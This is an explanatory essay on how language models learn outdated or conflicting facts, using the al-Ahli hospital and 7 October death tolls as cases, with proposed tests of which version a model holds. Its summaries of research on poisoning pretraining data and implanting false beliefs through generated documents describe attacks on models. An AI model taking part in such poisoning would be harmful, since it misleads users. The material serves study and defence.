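The effect of the cutoff is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that 1,000 web pages report a death toll in the three weeks after an attack, and officials then lower it. Within a month, publishers correct 200 of these pages and leave the other 800 as they were. Another 200 pages with the new toll appear in that month, and 100 more in every month after it. If the training data includes each page once, the share with the old toll is

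share = pages with the old toll ÷ all pages with either toll

| End of the training data | Old toll | New toll | Share with the old toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0 | 0 | None |
| Just before the correction | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 month after the correction | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| 6 months after | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 24 months after | 800 | 2,700 | 23% |

A month after the correction, most pages still give the old toll. Their share falls below half only after five months, and after two years almost a quarter of the pages still give the old toll because nobody has updated them.

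Keeping repeated crawls slows the decline in the old toll's share, because pages that have been online longer have had more chances to get into the data. Suppose crawls run 1, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months after the correction, each one saves every page, and the developer keeps all the captures. The old toll then appears 5 × 800 = 4,000 times and the new one 400 + 900 + 1,500 + 2,100 + 2,700 = 7,600 times, so the old toll's share after two years is 34% instead of 23%. With only the first two crawls, six months after the correction, the old toll would still appear more often than the new one, 1,600 times to 1,300.

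Real crawls don't save every page each time, and the crawler returns less often to pages that haven't changed. Both reduce the old toll's share. Fading interest has the opposite effect, because if new pages stop appearing a few months after the event, the share stops falling no matter how late the cutoff is.

The two main examples probably differ most here. Articles about the war still mention the 7 October toll as background, so the corrected figure of 1,200 keeps becoming more common relative to 1,400. Far fewer people still write about the explosion at al-Ahli, and those who do are more likely to discuss who caused it than how many died. The training data for a model with a 2026 cutoff therefore probably contains the corrected 7 October toll far more often than the old one, while "500" may still make up much of what it contains about the al-Ahli toll.

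## Predicting which version a model learns

Suppose two-thirds of the texts in a training set give an attack's old death toll and one-third give the corrected one. A model that reproduced those proportions exactly would assign the old toll a probability of two-thirds. A chatbot set to pick the most probable figure would then always answer with the old toll, and would switch only if the corrected toll's probability rose above one-half. If the texts gave more than two figures, the most probable one could have a probability well below one-half.

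Real models depart from these proportions. Since 2024, researchers have tested what shifts the proportions, mostly by training models on invented people and events so that they can control every text on the subject.

### Repetition and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps (updates of the model's parameters), either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. The researchers then tracked the probability the model gave to the right ending of sentences based on each passage.

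Each encounter raised that probability, which then sank again as training moved on to other text. Repeated encounters added up if the fact came back before the earlier gain had faded. The fading was quick at first and then slowed:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

With steps counted from the peak after the last encounter, the model lost as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The constant a measures how fast the model forgets. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the constant for exact sentences was 0.25 after word-for-word copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Copies gave a bigger boost at first, but the two groups were about equal by the end of the 2,000-step test.

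A model may therefore learn less from a hundred copies of one wire story than from a hundred separately written accounts. The difference in forgetting is modest, though, and it reversed late in training for questions that combine several sentences.

Chang and colleagues also infer a minimum frequency for learning a fact. If the encounters with a fact are too far apart, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Both "500" and "471" probably appear often enough to exceed that minimum, but David Zweig's doubts about where the 500 came from may not.

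In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies and tracked what it learned throughout training. The model first learned which answers were common, such as the cities people tend to come from. Its performance then stalled while it developed an internal mechanism for linking names to facts, and it learned about individuals only after that. When some people appeared far more often than others, the stall was shorter, but the model learned about the rarer people more slowly. As soon as it started to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of text about attacks in general could produce a plausible toll for an attack that its training data barely covered.

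Results from a real pretraining run also suggest that repetition helps a model learn a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared the estimated frequency of facts with a model's recall at six points in its training. In every language, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this correlation grew stronger as training went on. Frequent facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, so this comparison alone can't show that repetition caused the better recall.

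*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that started from the same trained model each time and varied only how often further training linked one of two competing candidates to a keyword. In all nine runs, across three models, the model shifted towards the candidate with more exposure. But the average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model (0.531 against 0.054). Counting copies can therefore predict the direction of the shift much better than its size.

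### Style, source and consistency

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the kind of text, such as a news report, encyclopedia article or forum post, affects which claim a model favors when texts disagree. They wrote two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, with each biography told in five texts. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these texts, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Finally, they checked which version the model gave more probability, where a 50% split would mean no preference.

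| Comparison | Tests in which the first version won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper style against novel style | 63.9% |
| Newspaper style against social media style | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper style against scientific reports | 50.3% |

The averages hide a wide spread. Newspapers beat novels in 80.1% of the tests on birth dates but only 55.0% of those on employers.

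Li and colleagues suspected that the model preferred newspaper style because such texts usually agree with the rest of the training data. They added neutral texts that supported either the newspapers' or the novels' version of the facts about some people, then tested the model on other people. When the added texts supported both equally, the model no longer preferred newspapers to novels. When nine in ten supported the novels, the model favoured the novels' version for the other people too, apparently because it had learned which kind of text tends to agree with the majority.

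A preference for newspaper style probably has little effect on whether a model learns "500 killed" or "471 killed", since both figures appeared in professional news reports. It could matter more for a rumour that spread mainly on social media.

A later experiment found that the apparent authority of a source has little effect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 40,000 generated documents that all presented the same false claim as true. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made no real difference. Restating the claim plainly and having the documents agree with each other mattered much more. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that style has some influence.

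The false claim usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. These figures don't transfer directly to pretraining, where the documents would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. In the same experiment, a wider range of document types barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the claim in related reasoning. A model that saw a toll mainly in near-identical headlines might therefore repeat it when asked, but use it less when estimating, say, how many ambulances the hospital needed.

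Two other studies gave models conflicting texts along with the question, so they bear more on chatbots that search the web than on training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open-weight models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), changes in models' answers correlated slightly more with a source's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), though both correlations were tiny.

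It would be convenient if training favoured accurate claims for their own sake. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. The measure was the correct answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total P of all the possible wrong answers)

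A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% for the correct answers, and smaller models showed no preference for them. When every error followed the same false rule, scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and the shortfall below 50% came from a difference in solution length. The pattern has exceptions, because models somewhat preferred the correct answers over another kind of consistent error.

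An outdated death toll resembles the consistent errors more than the random ones, because many outlets repeat the same number. If the results from mathematics carry over, a model will probably not favour 471 over 500 when both are equally common. The same reasoning applies to the cause of the explosion, because each side's account is coherent and widely repeated.

### What a correction teaches

Some texts mention an old claim only to correct it. Li et al. and Slocum et al. trained their models on texts that assert a claim, so their results don't show how such a correction affects a model. The table gives the likely effects, inferred from how a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

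| Wording | Likely effect of training on it |
|---|---|
| "The explosion killed 500 people." | Makes 500 more probable as a direct answer |
| "The health ministry counted 471 dead." | Makes 471 more probable, especially when the question mentions the ministry |
| "Early reports of 500 deaths were wrong." | Links 500 to early reports and to error, but supplies no other figure |
| "The ministry counted 471 dead, not the 500 first reported." | Links 471 to the ministry's count and 500 to the first reports |

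If this is right, a correction that gives the new figure in an ordinary sentence is more useful than one that only withdraws the old figure. A model trained on PBS's updated al-Ahli story, for instance, still gets the old toll of 500 and no replacement.

Corrections also make it harder to count how often each version appears in a training set. Articles about the press's mistakes in covering al-Ahli have to repeat "500" to explain what went wrong, so a search for that figure finds them along with the original reports. An estimate should count texts that assert the old toll separately from texts that quote it.

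### Does the first claim win?

Many people would expect a model to learn the first version of a story, because outlets publish most heavily in the first hours and days, they correct only some of those pages, and fewer people write about the event later. Chang and colleagues' results seem to support this, since a passage boosted the model most the first time the model encountered it.

But developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so a model could encounter either version first. A 2025 report on al-Ahli may come before a story from the evening of the explosion. Chang and colleagues also did not find that a model learns more from a passage early in pretraining than from one late in pretraining.

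In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) invented 25,000 people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, then trained small models on the same records either in date order or shuffled. The models trained in date order did best on the most recent records and quickly forgot the earlier ones. When the training data repeated, they relearned the old facts and then forgot them again. Models trained on shuffled records did well on every period.

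The explanation lies in how useful a date is for predicting the next word:

benefit of the date = lowest possible loss without the date − lowest possible loss with it

Loss is the penalty for giving the correct word a low probability. If half of a person's records name one employer and half name another, a model that ignores the year can at best give each employer a probability of 1/2. Knowing the year reduces the loss by one bit per prediction. When the records are in date order, neighbouring records usually name the same employer, so knowing the year reduces the loss by almost nothing and training gives the model little pressure to use it. Shuffling puts different employers side by side, which forces the model to learn which employer belongs to which year.

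Models trained on shuffled data can use this to tell an old toll from a new one if the texts are dated. Where the dates are missing, as in some cleaned copies of Wikipedia, the model probably has to rely on frequency and wording. This second point is an inference from Zhao and Zhu's explanation.

Order can still matter when a developer trains in stages. A Wikipedia dump used only in the final stage would probably have more influence because it came last. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, show that models retain a trace of such stages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in turn. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more rounds of training on all the sets mixed together, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for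 guessing. When they retrained the model on one of the earlier sets, that set's trace moved to the most recent position. The trace therefore depends more on when the model last saw the data than on when it first did, but the experiment did not test which of two conflicting claims the model would repeat.

Ordinary models hold old and new versions of many facts at once. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. Where a model could produce the new name when given a date, it still favoured the old name by default in 4–10% of cases. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the new name in 61–81% of those cases.

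A model does sometimes give the older answer even though it has learned the newer one, but this was far from usual. The 4–10% figure probably understates the problem for recent changes, because Hossain and colleagues excluded every case in which the model could not readily produce the new name. A former president may also have had years of coverage, whereas the "500" figure for al-Ahli had less than a day before the ministry published another.

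*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examines where conflicting versions of a fact compete inside a model. It compares a copy of GPT-2 XL trained on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people with a copy trained without the conflicts. Both copies grew more certain of their answers through most of their 48 layers, the successive stages of processing, but from about the 40th layer the copy trained on conflicting biographies became less certain again. The two versions of a biography seem to coexist and compete in these late layers, which would explain why small changes in a question can bring out a different answer. Changing the answer by altering the model's internal activity was harder for real facts than for invented ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying in the activity of a single layer from a copy trained without the conflicts changed the answer in up to 62% of the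 invented cases and 43% of the real ones.

These results count against the idea that a model learns an early claim over later ones because it came first. The model can still learn the early claim because more texts repeat it, so when outlets cover a story heavily for three days and then drop it, the result may look the same as if order mattered.

### False content after chat training

After pretraining, developers train a chatbot on example conversations and then on people's preferences between answers, but this doesn't necessarily remove a false claim learned in pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted content. In one test, the planted content made false comparisons, for example about which of two rivers is longer. After both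 stages of chat training, the models still favoured the false answers more often than models without the planted content.

The study is better known for finding that planted content making up just 0.001% of the training data could still make a chatbot produce gibberish after chat training, but the group did not test false beliefs below 0.1%. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons in the test if they had equal shares. Few outdated claims about a single event are likely to get that much text in a training set that small.

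For al-Ahli, the study's main lesson is that a developer can't count on chat training to correct an outdated death toll. Training on ordinary conversations about recipes and computer code is unlikely to change the toll a model has learned. Zucchet and colleagues did find that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged their model's knowledge of the earlier ones, but their fine-tuning consisted entirely of new facts of the same kind.

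### "500 killed" and the cause of the explosion

The table applies the evidence to the two first-night claims and marks how much of each step is known.

| Step | "500 killed" | "An Israeli airstrike" | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim was in the first headlines | Yes | Yes | Documented |
| Its source replaced it | Yes, with 471 a day later | No | Documented |
| More texts assert it than any rival claim | Possibly | Probably not in English | Inferred, without a count |
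| More repetition makes a model favour it | Likely | Likely | Measured, but on other facts |
| A given model repeats it | Uncertain | Uncertain | Inferred |

The strongest reason to expect a model to learn "500 killed" is that many publishers never changed their first stories. Another is that the rival figures vary, so 500 can lead without a majority. Suppose 100 texts state a toll, of which 40 give 500, 35 give 471 and 25 give various lower estimates. If one of the 35 is a Wikipedia article that the developer includes six times, as the makers of the Common Pile did with Wikimedia text, 471 ties with 500 at 40 copies each. A modest choice about the training mix could therefore decide which figure the model learns.

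Later and longer accounts tend to give 471. Wikipedia's article gives it in the introduction, and reports that examine the death toll usually start from the health ministry's count. Many copies of "500" come from a few news agency stories, so deduplication may remove some, and the rest may influence the model less than separate accounts would. A model with a 2026 cutoff will most plausibly answer 471 when a question mentions the health ministry or reads like an encyclopedia entry, and is more likely to answer 500 when a question echoes the first headlines. This is a guess based on these mechanisms, and a count of the texts could show it is wrong.

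The cause of the explosion is a harder test of the idea that models learn the earliest claims. The first headlines blamed an Israeli airstrike, but most of the long English-language investigations that came later leaned towards a Palestinian rocket or left the question open. Wikipedia's introduction also called the rocket explanation a "consensus" for a time. A model trained mainly on English text is therefore more likely to give the rocket explanation or describe a dispute, while one trained on more Arabic text might favour the airstrike explanation. Both predictions are inferences, and the frequency of an explanation in the training data is not evidence of what happened.

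Reports of a later event may also affect the answer. In April 2025 an Israeli strike hit the same hospital, and reports of it put "Israeli strike" close to "al-Ahli". *When the Wrong Key Wins* suggests that such associations can shift a model's choice between two candidates even when other details in the question point to the right one. Someone who asks what hit al-Ahli without giving a date may get an answer about the 2023 explosion that takes some of its wording from reports of the 2025 strike.

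## Testing which version a model holds

How directly researchers can test these predictions depends on what the developer has released. Some developers publish the training data, so researchers can count the texts that give each death toll. Others publish only the model's parameters, which researchers can use to calculate the probability the model assigns to each toll. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish neither for their best models, so researchers can only examine the models' answers.

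The test needs facts that differ between dated versions of a source, such as the death tolls of 500 and 471 for al-Ahli, or Israel's death tolls of 1,400 and 1,200 for the 7 October attack. It also needs control facts that never changed, such as the number of hostages Israeli forces rescued from Nuseirat in June 2024, which was four. If a model gets the controls wrong as often as it gives old tolls, it probably knows little about the conflict, and its old tolls are weak evidence that it learned an early version.

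### Searching public training data

The search engine introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024) can count how often any phrase appears in a trillion tokens of text. It sorts every position in the text by the words that follow, like entries in a dictionary, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists the collections anyone can search, including the Pile, C4, RedPajama and the full training data of several OLMo 2 models.

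A search that combines phrases, such as "Ahli Arab Hospital OR Baptist Hospital AND 500 killed OR 500 people", counts the places where either hospital name occurs within 100 tokens of either phrase with "500". If any phrase in the search has more than 50,000 matches, the engine only estimates the count from a sample and may return zero for a combination that does occur. Rare phrases are therefore safer than a bare "500".

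The Pile, C4 and RedPajama can be used to check a search, because their text is older than the explosion. Any match in them must be about something else, so a search that finds many is too broad.

Before anyone tests OLMo 2 on the al-Ahli explosion, its training data needs to be searched for the hospital's name near "October 2023". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives December 2023 as the cutoff of the model's Wikipedia text, but the first OLMo models used a dump from March 2023, before the explosion. About 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens come from a single web collection, DCLM-baseline, which may contain nothing from after the explosion. If the search finds nothing, the model's answers about the explosion are probably guesses, whatever its stated cutoff.

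Olmo 3 is a better candidate. Its training data includes pages crawled between September 2024 and June 2025, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). But the developers kept only the 2.83% of those pages that scored highest on a quality filter, and many came from scientific and educational sites, so this part of the training data may include little news about Gaza.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search index compressed to 44% of the size of the text, which makes it practical to search whole crawls. Its *API Endpoint* page now lists the seven main Common Crawl crawls from January to July 2025, about 65 terabytes of text. These crawls show which claims were still online more than a year after the explosion, though no developer trains on them unfiltered. The engine matches exact characters, including capitals, so "Ahli Arab Hospital" finds both the "al-Ahli" and "Al-Ahli"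 spellings. It can't search for a combination of phrases, but it returns up to 10,000 characters on either side of a match, enough to see which death toll a page gives.

Xu and colleagues used the engine to find test questions that had leaked into crawls, and their method can also help to find a Wikipedia revision. They cut a text into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculate

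share found = pieces that occur in the crawl ÷ all pieces

A text falls in the most contaminated class if the crawl contains 80% or more of its pieces. At six characters a word including the space, a 100-word introduction has 92 overlapping pieces, and a death toll near the middle appears in nine of them. If the crawl holds only the version with the old toll, it still contains 83 of the new version's 92 pieces, or 90%. The overall share therefore doesn't distinguish the two revisions, and a researcher has to look at the nine pieces that include the toll.

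OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, from a model's answer back to its training data. It finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and retrieves up to ten documents for each (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For OLMo 2 32B it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, and tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. It also works with Olmo 3, according to the developer's announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OLMoTrace keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, so it is better to ask the model for a paragraph about the explosion than for a single number.

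Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence that it is true. The lack of a match is also weak evidence that a model never saw a passage, because it may have trained on "killed 471 people" and produced "left 471 dead". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this problem in code. When variables were renamed, OLMoTrace was about 30 to 45 points worse than a rival method at ranking the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

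### Comparing probabilities in an open model

Anyone can run an open-weight model offline, which rules out web search as the source of a correct answer. The base version, from before chat training, is better to test if the developer has released it, because chat training can change how a model answers.

A tester can compare the death tolls by giving the model an opening such as "The explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital on 17 October 2023 killed" and reading the probabilities of "500" and "471" as the next word. Some models split numbers into several tokens, in which case the tester must multiply the probabilities of those tokens.

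Round numbers have an advantage, because 500 is a common estimate for all sorts of disasters and 471 is not. To correct for this, repeat the test with an invented hospital:

shift towards 471 = (P(471) ÷ P(500) for al-Ahli) ÷ (P(471) ÷ P(500) for the invented hospital)

As a made-up example, suppose the model gives 471 a probability of 3% and 500 a probability of 6% for al-Ahli, but 0.2% and 4% for the invented hospital. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.5 for al-Ahli and 0.05 for the invented hospital, so the shift is 10. This model would still answer 500 more often than 471, but it has almost certainly learned something about the 471 figure. If the shift were close to 1, the model might favor 500 only because it favors round numbers in general.

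Whole sentences from two dated versions of an article need a similar correction, because one may simply be more ordinary English. An older model can provide the baseline. Pythia's training data ends in 2020, so if it finds one sentence about the explosion more probable than another, the reason can only be style or general knowledge. The evidence that a newer model has seen version A and not version B is

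evidence for A = (log P(A) − log P(B)) in the newer model − (log P(A) − log P(B)) in the older model

A positive result favours A only weakly. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) tested how well such scores separate texts in OLMo 2's training data from similar texts outside it. It reports the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores as more familiar than a random outside text, so 0.5 is chance. Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.56 on pretraining text. The best methods averaged 0.68 across all stages of training, partly because curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text.

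Two revisions of one article should be even harder to tell apart. Shi and colleagues excluded any outside text that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data, and two revisions often share far more than that. The AUC of some methods also changed by as much as 0.42 when the training and outside texts differed in ways unrelated to training. A researcher who compares a 2023 introduction with a longer one from 2026 may therefore be measuring length or style.

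Perplexity also cannot date a single article, since Cheng and colleagues found that their curves became unreliable with as few as 50 articles. A single page's perplexity can change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, some articles in their collection turned into redirects for a month, which sharply changed the perplexity. Dating a model by the facts it knows is unreliable too. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried one test based on events and another based on current facts, and neither gave a clear year.

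### Questioning a closed model

Without access to the parameters, a researcher has to estimate the probabilities by asking the same things many times:

1. Write several dozen phrasings of each question in each language, and have a native speaker check the translations.
2. Turn off web search. To check that it is off, ask about something in that day's news, which the model should not know.
3. Start a new conversation for every question, so that one answer can't influence the next.
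4. Ask each phrasing several times, with control questions mixed in, and record the date, the settings and the exact model.
5. Count every answer, including refusals.

If search is on, a correct answer is almost no evidence of what a model learned in training. In February 2026, researchers asked six commercial chatbots about details in BBC stories published the same day, which no training data could have contained. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise, so a test should keep loaded questions separate from neutral ones. Models can also answer wrongly with search on. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) includes an Arabic question about how many people the authorities evacuated from a flooded Moroccan city. GPT-5 chose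 a wrong answer, although BBC Arabic had reported about 180,000.

The programming interface is better than the consumer app for studying what a model learned because it gives the researcher more control over search and instructions. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots through the interface, Google complained that the developer channel "isn't representative of how most people use AI". That is a serious objection to a study of what the public sees.

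Questions should be open-ended rather than multiple-choice. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected questions about events after OLMo 2's release and kept only those that three sizes of the model never answered correctly in 11 tries each. Given the same questions with a list of options, the largest model picked the right one about 44% of the time. A model that picks 471 from a list may therefore never have learned that figure.

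Asking a model whether it is sure of its answer helps little. In the same study, models correctly judged their own answers 83% of the time on material from their training data, but only 49% of the time, about chance, on material they had not seen.

A model may have learned the right answer even if it gives a wrong one. On rare facts, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models often hold rare facts that they fail to express. A model that answers 500 might still answer 471 when the question is phrased differently, which is another reason to test many phrasings.

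### A worked test on al-Ahli

The questions should name the date, because an Israeli strike hit the same hospital in April 2025. They should also say "explosion", not "strike" or "bombing", which favours one side's account of the cause. Four examples, each of which would need many variants, are:

- How many people died in the explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023?
- What death toll did Gaza's health ministry report for that explosion?
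- How many were killed in the Gaza hospital blast of 17 October 2023?
- What caused the explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital on 17 October 2023?

In the actual test, the second question would repeat the name and date, since each question starts a new conversation. Comparing the answers to the second and third questions tests whether mentioning the ministry makes the model more likely to answer 471, and whether echoing the headlines makes it more likely to answer 500.

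Two people should then code each answer separately, without knowing which model gave it:

| Code | Answer about the toll | Answer about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early claim | Gives 500 dead as the toll | States that it was an Israeli airstrike |
| Corrected claim | Gives 471, the ministry's later count | Not used, because nobody has settled the cause |
| Account of the dispute | Gives 471 alongside lower estimates, or says the toll is disputed | Reports both the Israeli and the Palestinian account |
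| Other single claim | Gives some other figure as the toll | States that it was a Palestinian rocket |
| No usable answer | Refuses, or says only "hundreds" | Refuses, or names no cause |
| Wrong event | Describes another attack | Describes another attack |

If an answer mentions 500 only to say that the ministry later reported 471, it counts as giving the corrected claim. For the cause, "early claim" refers only to when the claim appeared, because the airstrike account is still contested. An answer that reports both accounts is not an error and may be the most accurate one available.

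The sample has to be large enough to separate a real difference from chance. Suppose a researcher wants to tell whether a model gives the early toll in 10% of its English answers and 20% of its Arabic ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed in each language is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

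With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, this is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 answers in each language. Twenty answers would be far too few, since rates of 10% and 20% would differ by only two answers.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same phrasing tend to resemble each other. If each phrasing is asked m times and r is the correlation between its answers, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1) × r times as large. If r is 0.1, the test needs about 570 answers in each language with 20 repeats of each phrasing, but only about 275 with five. Writing new phrasings is therefore more efficient than repeating old ones.

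The figures in this table are invented to show how the results might look:

| Answers about the toll (invented) | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Early claim | 20 | 40 |
| Corrected claim | 110 | 90 |
| Account of the dispute | 50 | 30 |
| No usable answer | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

If the answers are independent, the 10-point difference in the early claim has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably real. Leaving out the unusable answers changes the rates to 11% and 25%, so a report should give both sets of rates.

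If the same model got 4% of the control questions wrong in English and 12% in Arabic, most of the gap in its answers about the toll could come from weaker Arabic in general. Only the remainder would be evidence that its Arabic training data contained more of the early toll.

Even a well-run test leaves several explanations open:

| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
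| 500 | The model favours the early claim | A habit of giving round numbers, or a toll from another event |
| 471 | The model can produce the corrected figure | Later training, or a search that was still on |
| A refusal or a vague summary | Very little | Caution learned in chat training, or no knowledge of the event |
| Both accounts of the cause | The model may have learned about the dispute | Chat training that encourages balanced answers |

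### Published tests on the conflict

No one appears to have published a test that asked models about the al-Ahli explosion and sorted the answers by version. In the closest experiment, reported in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2025), Steinert and Kazenwadel took 50 Israeli airstrikes from a conflict database and asked GPT-3.5 how many people each had killed, 50 times in Hebrew and 50 times in Arabic. The estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, with an uncertainty of 11 percentage points. For 50 Turkish airstrikes, the estimates were 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

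The model also denied knowing of the Israeli attack, or described a different one, more often in Hebrew (50 answers) than in Arabic (seven). Steinert and Kazenwadel left these evasive answers out of the main result. If they had counted them as zero deaths, the average gap would have been more than 50%.

Higher death tolls in Arabic news don't explain the gap well. For the strikes that Steinert and Kazenwadel could find in Arabic news reports, the reported tolls matched the database, while GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were significantly higher than both. They think the model was giving tolls from better-known attacks or running totals. If so, many of its wrong answers came from the wrong event rather than from an old version of the right one. A study of al-Ahli would have to separate those two errors, which is why the coding above has a category for the wrong event.

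The experiment began before the Gaza war, and every question about the Israeli attacks called the event an Israeli airstrike, which would prejudge the cause of the al-Ahli explosion. A smaller run with GPT-4, on ten of the Israeli and ten of the Turkish airstrikes, showed the same pattern, but Steinert and Kazenwadel call that evidence tentative. Their main result has also been revised since the 2023 preprint, *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, which put the gap at 27%. A model whose training data ended that year could have learned only that figure.

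Newer studies have tested more models but not specific death tolls. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request 100 times with a description of a different imaginary user each time. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.91 for how similar their answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Scores depended on both the topic and the model's developer. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so a model that gave everyone the same outdated toll would score well. Its control is still worth copying, because the researchers also asked each question 100 times for the same imaginary user to measure how much answers vary by chance.

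*Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how seven open-weight models treated the same action when different countries carried it out, using 5,600 pairs of prompts. Every model treated countries in tension or active conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of the difference arose because models refused to answer, or rejected the question's premise, for some countries but not others. If a model refuses questions that blame one side for the al-Ahli hospital explosion more often than questions that blame the other, its remaining answers will give a distorted picture of what it learned.

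Individual errors can't show how common a problem is. The German broadcaster DW reported that the chatbot Grok had dated a recent photograph of a starving child in Gaza to 2016 and placed it in Yemen. Like many of GPT-3.5's errors, this one involved the wrong event, and one answer isn't enough to tell whether it came from training, a search or a mistake in matching the image.

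## Choosing revisions and keeping answers current

A developer can keep some outdated death tolls out of a model by carefully choosing which revisions to train on. If the model has already learned an outdated toll, the developer can train it further, edit that one fact or let the model search when it answers. A contested claim also needs a policy for how the model should answer, because no revision or update will settle it.

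### Five rules applied to one article

Suppose an explosion kills people on a Monday evening, and a dump copies the Wikipedia article about it at noon on Wednesday. The article's invented history has six revisions:

| Revision | Saved | Death toll | Names a culprit | Time on the live page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday 20:00 | 300 | No | 14 hours |
| B | Tuesday 10:00 | 180 | No | 5 hours |
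| C | Tuesday 15:00 | 180 | Yes | 4 hours |
| D | Tuesday 19:00 | 180 | No | 6 hours |
| E | Wednesday 01:00 | 180 | Yes | 7 hours |
| F | Wednesday 08:00 | 180 | No | 4 hours so far |

Officials lowered the toll on Tuesday morning, an editor updated the article at once, and nobody has disputed the new figure. The edit war is about a sentence naming a culprit, which one editor added in revision C. Others have since removed it, restored it and removed it again, so revisions B, D and F have identical text.

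The simplest rule is to take the latest revision. Here that is F, which gives the current toll and doesn't name a culprit. The rule works here partly by luck, because a dump at 7 a.m. would have copied E.

A waiting rule takes the most recent revision that stood for a set time, say 12 hours. It would keep out most vandalism, but it can also select outdated text. Here, no revision after A lasted 12 hours because editors were arguing over the culprit. The rule therefore selects A, with its toll of 300, which officials had replaced 26 hours before the dump. On a busier page, such as the article on the Nuseirat hostage rescue, there might be no revision that qualifies.

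If the developer timed each sentence instead of each revision, the snapshot would include the toll, because "180" had been on the page for 26 hours. It would leave out the sentence about the culprit, which never lasted 12 hours, and this in effect favors the editors who kept removing it. The developer would also need the full revision history, and the resulting article might combine sentences that never appeared together.

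Neither version of the rule would have caught the error in Israel's first death toll for the 7 October attack, 1,400. That figure went unchallenged for at least two weeks because Israel had not yet revised it, so on 1 November 2023 it could have passed even a seven-day rule. Once Israel lowered the toll, the same rule would have kept 1,400 in new copies for another week. A sentence may last because editors agree on it or because nobody has checked it, so its age doesn't show that it is accurate.

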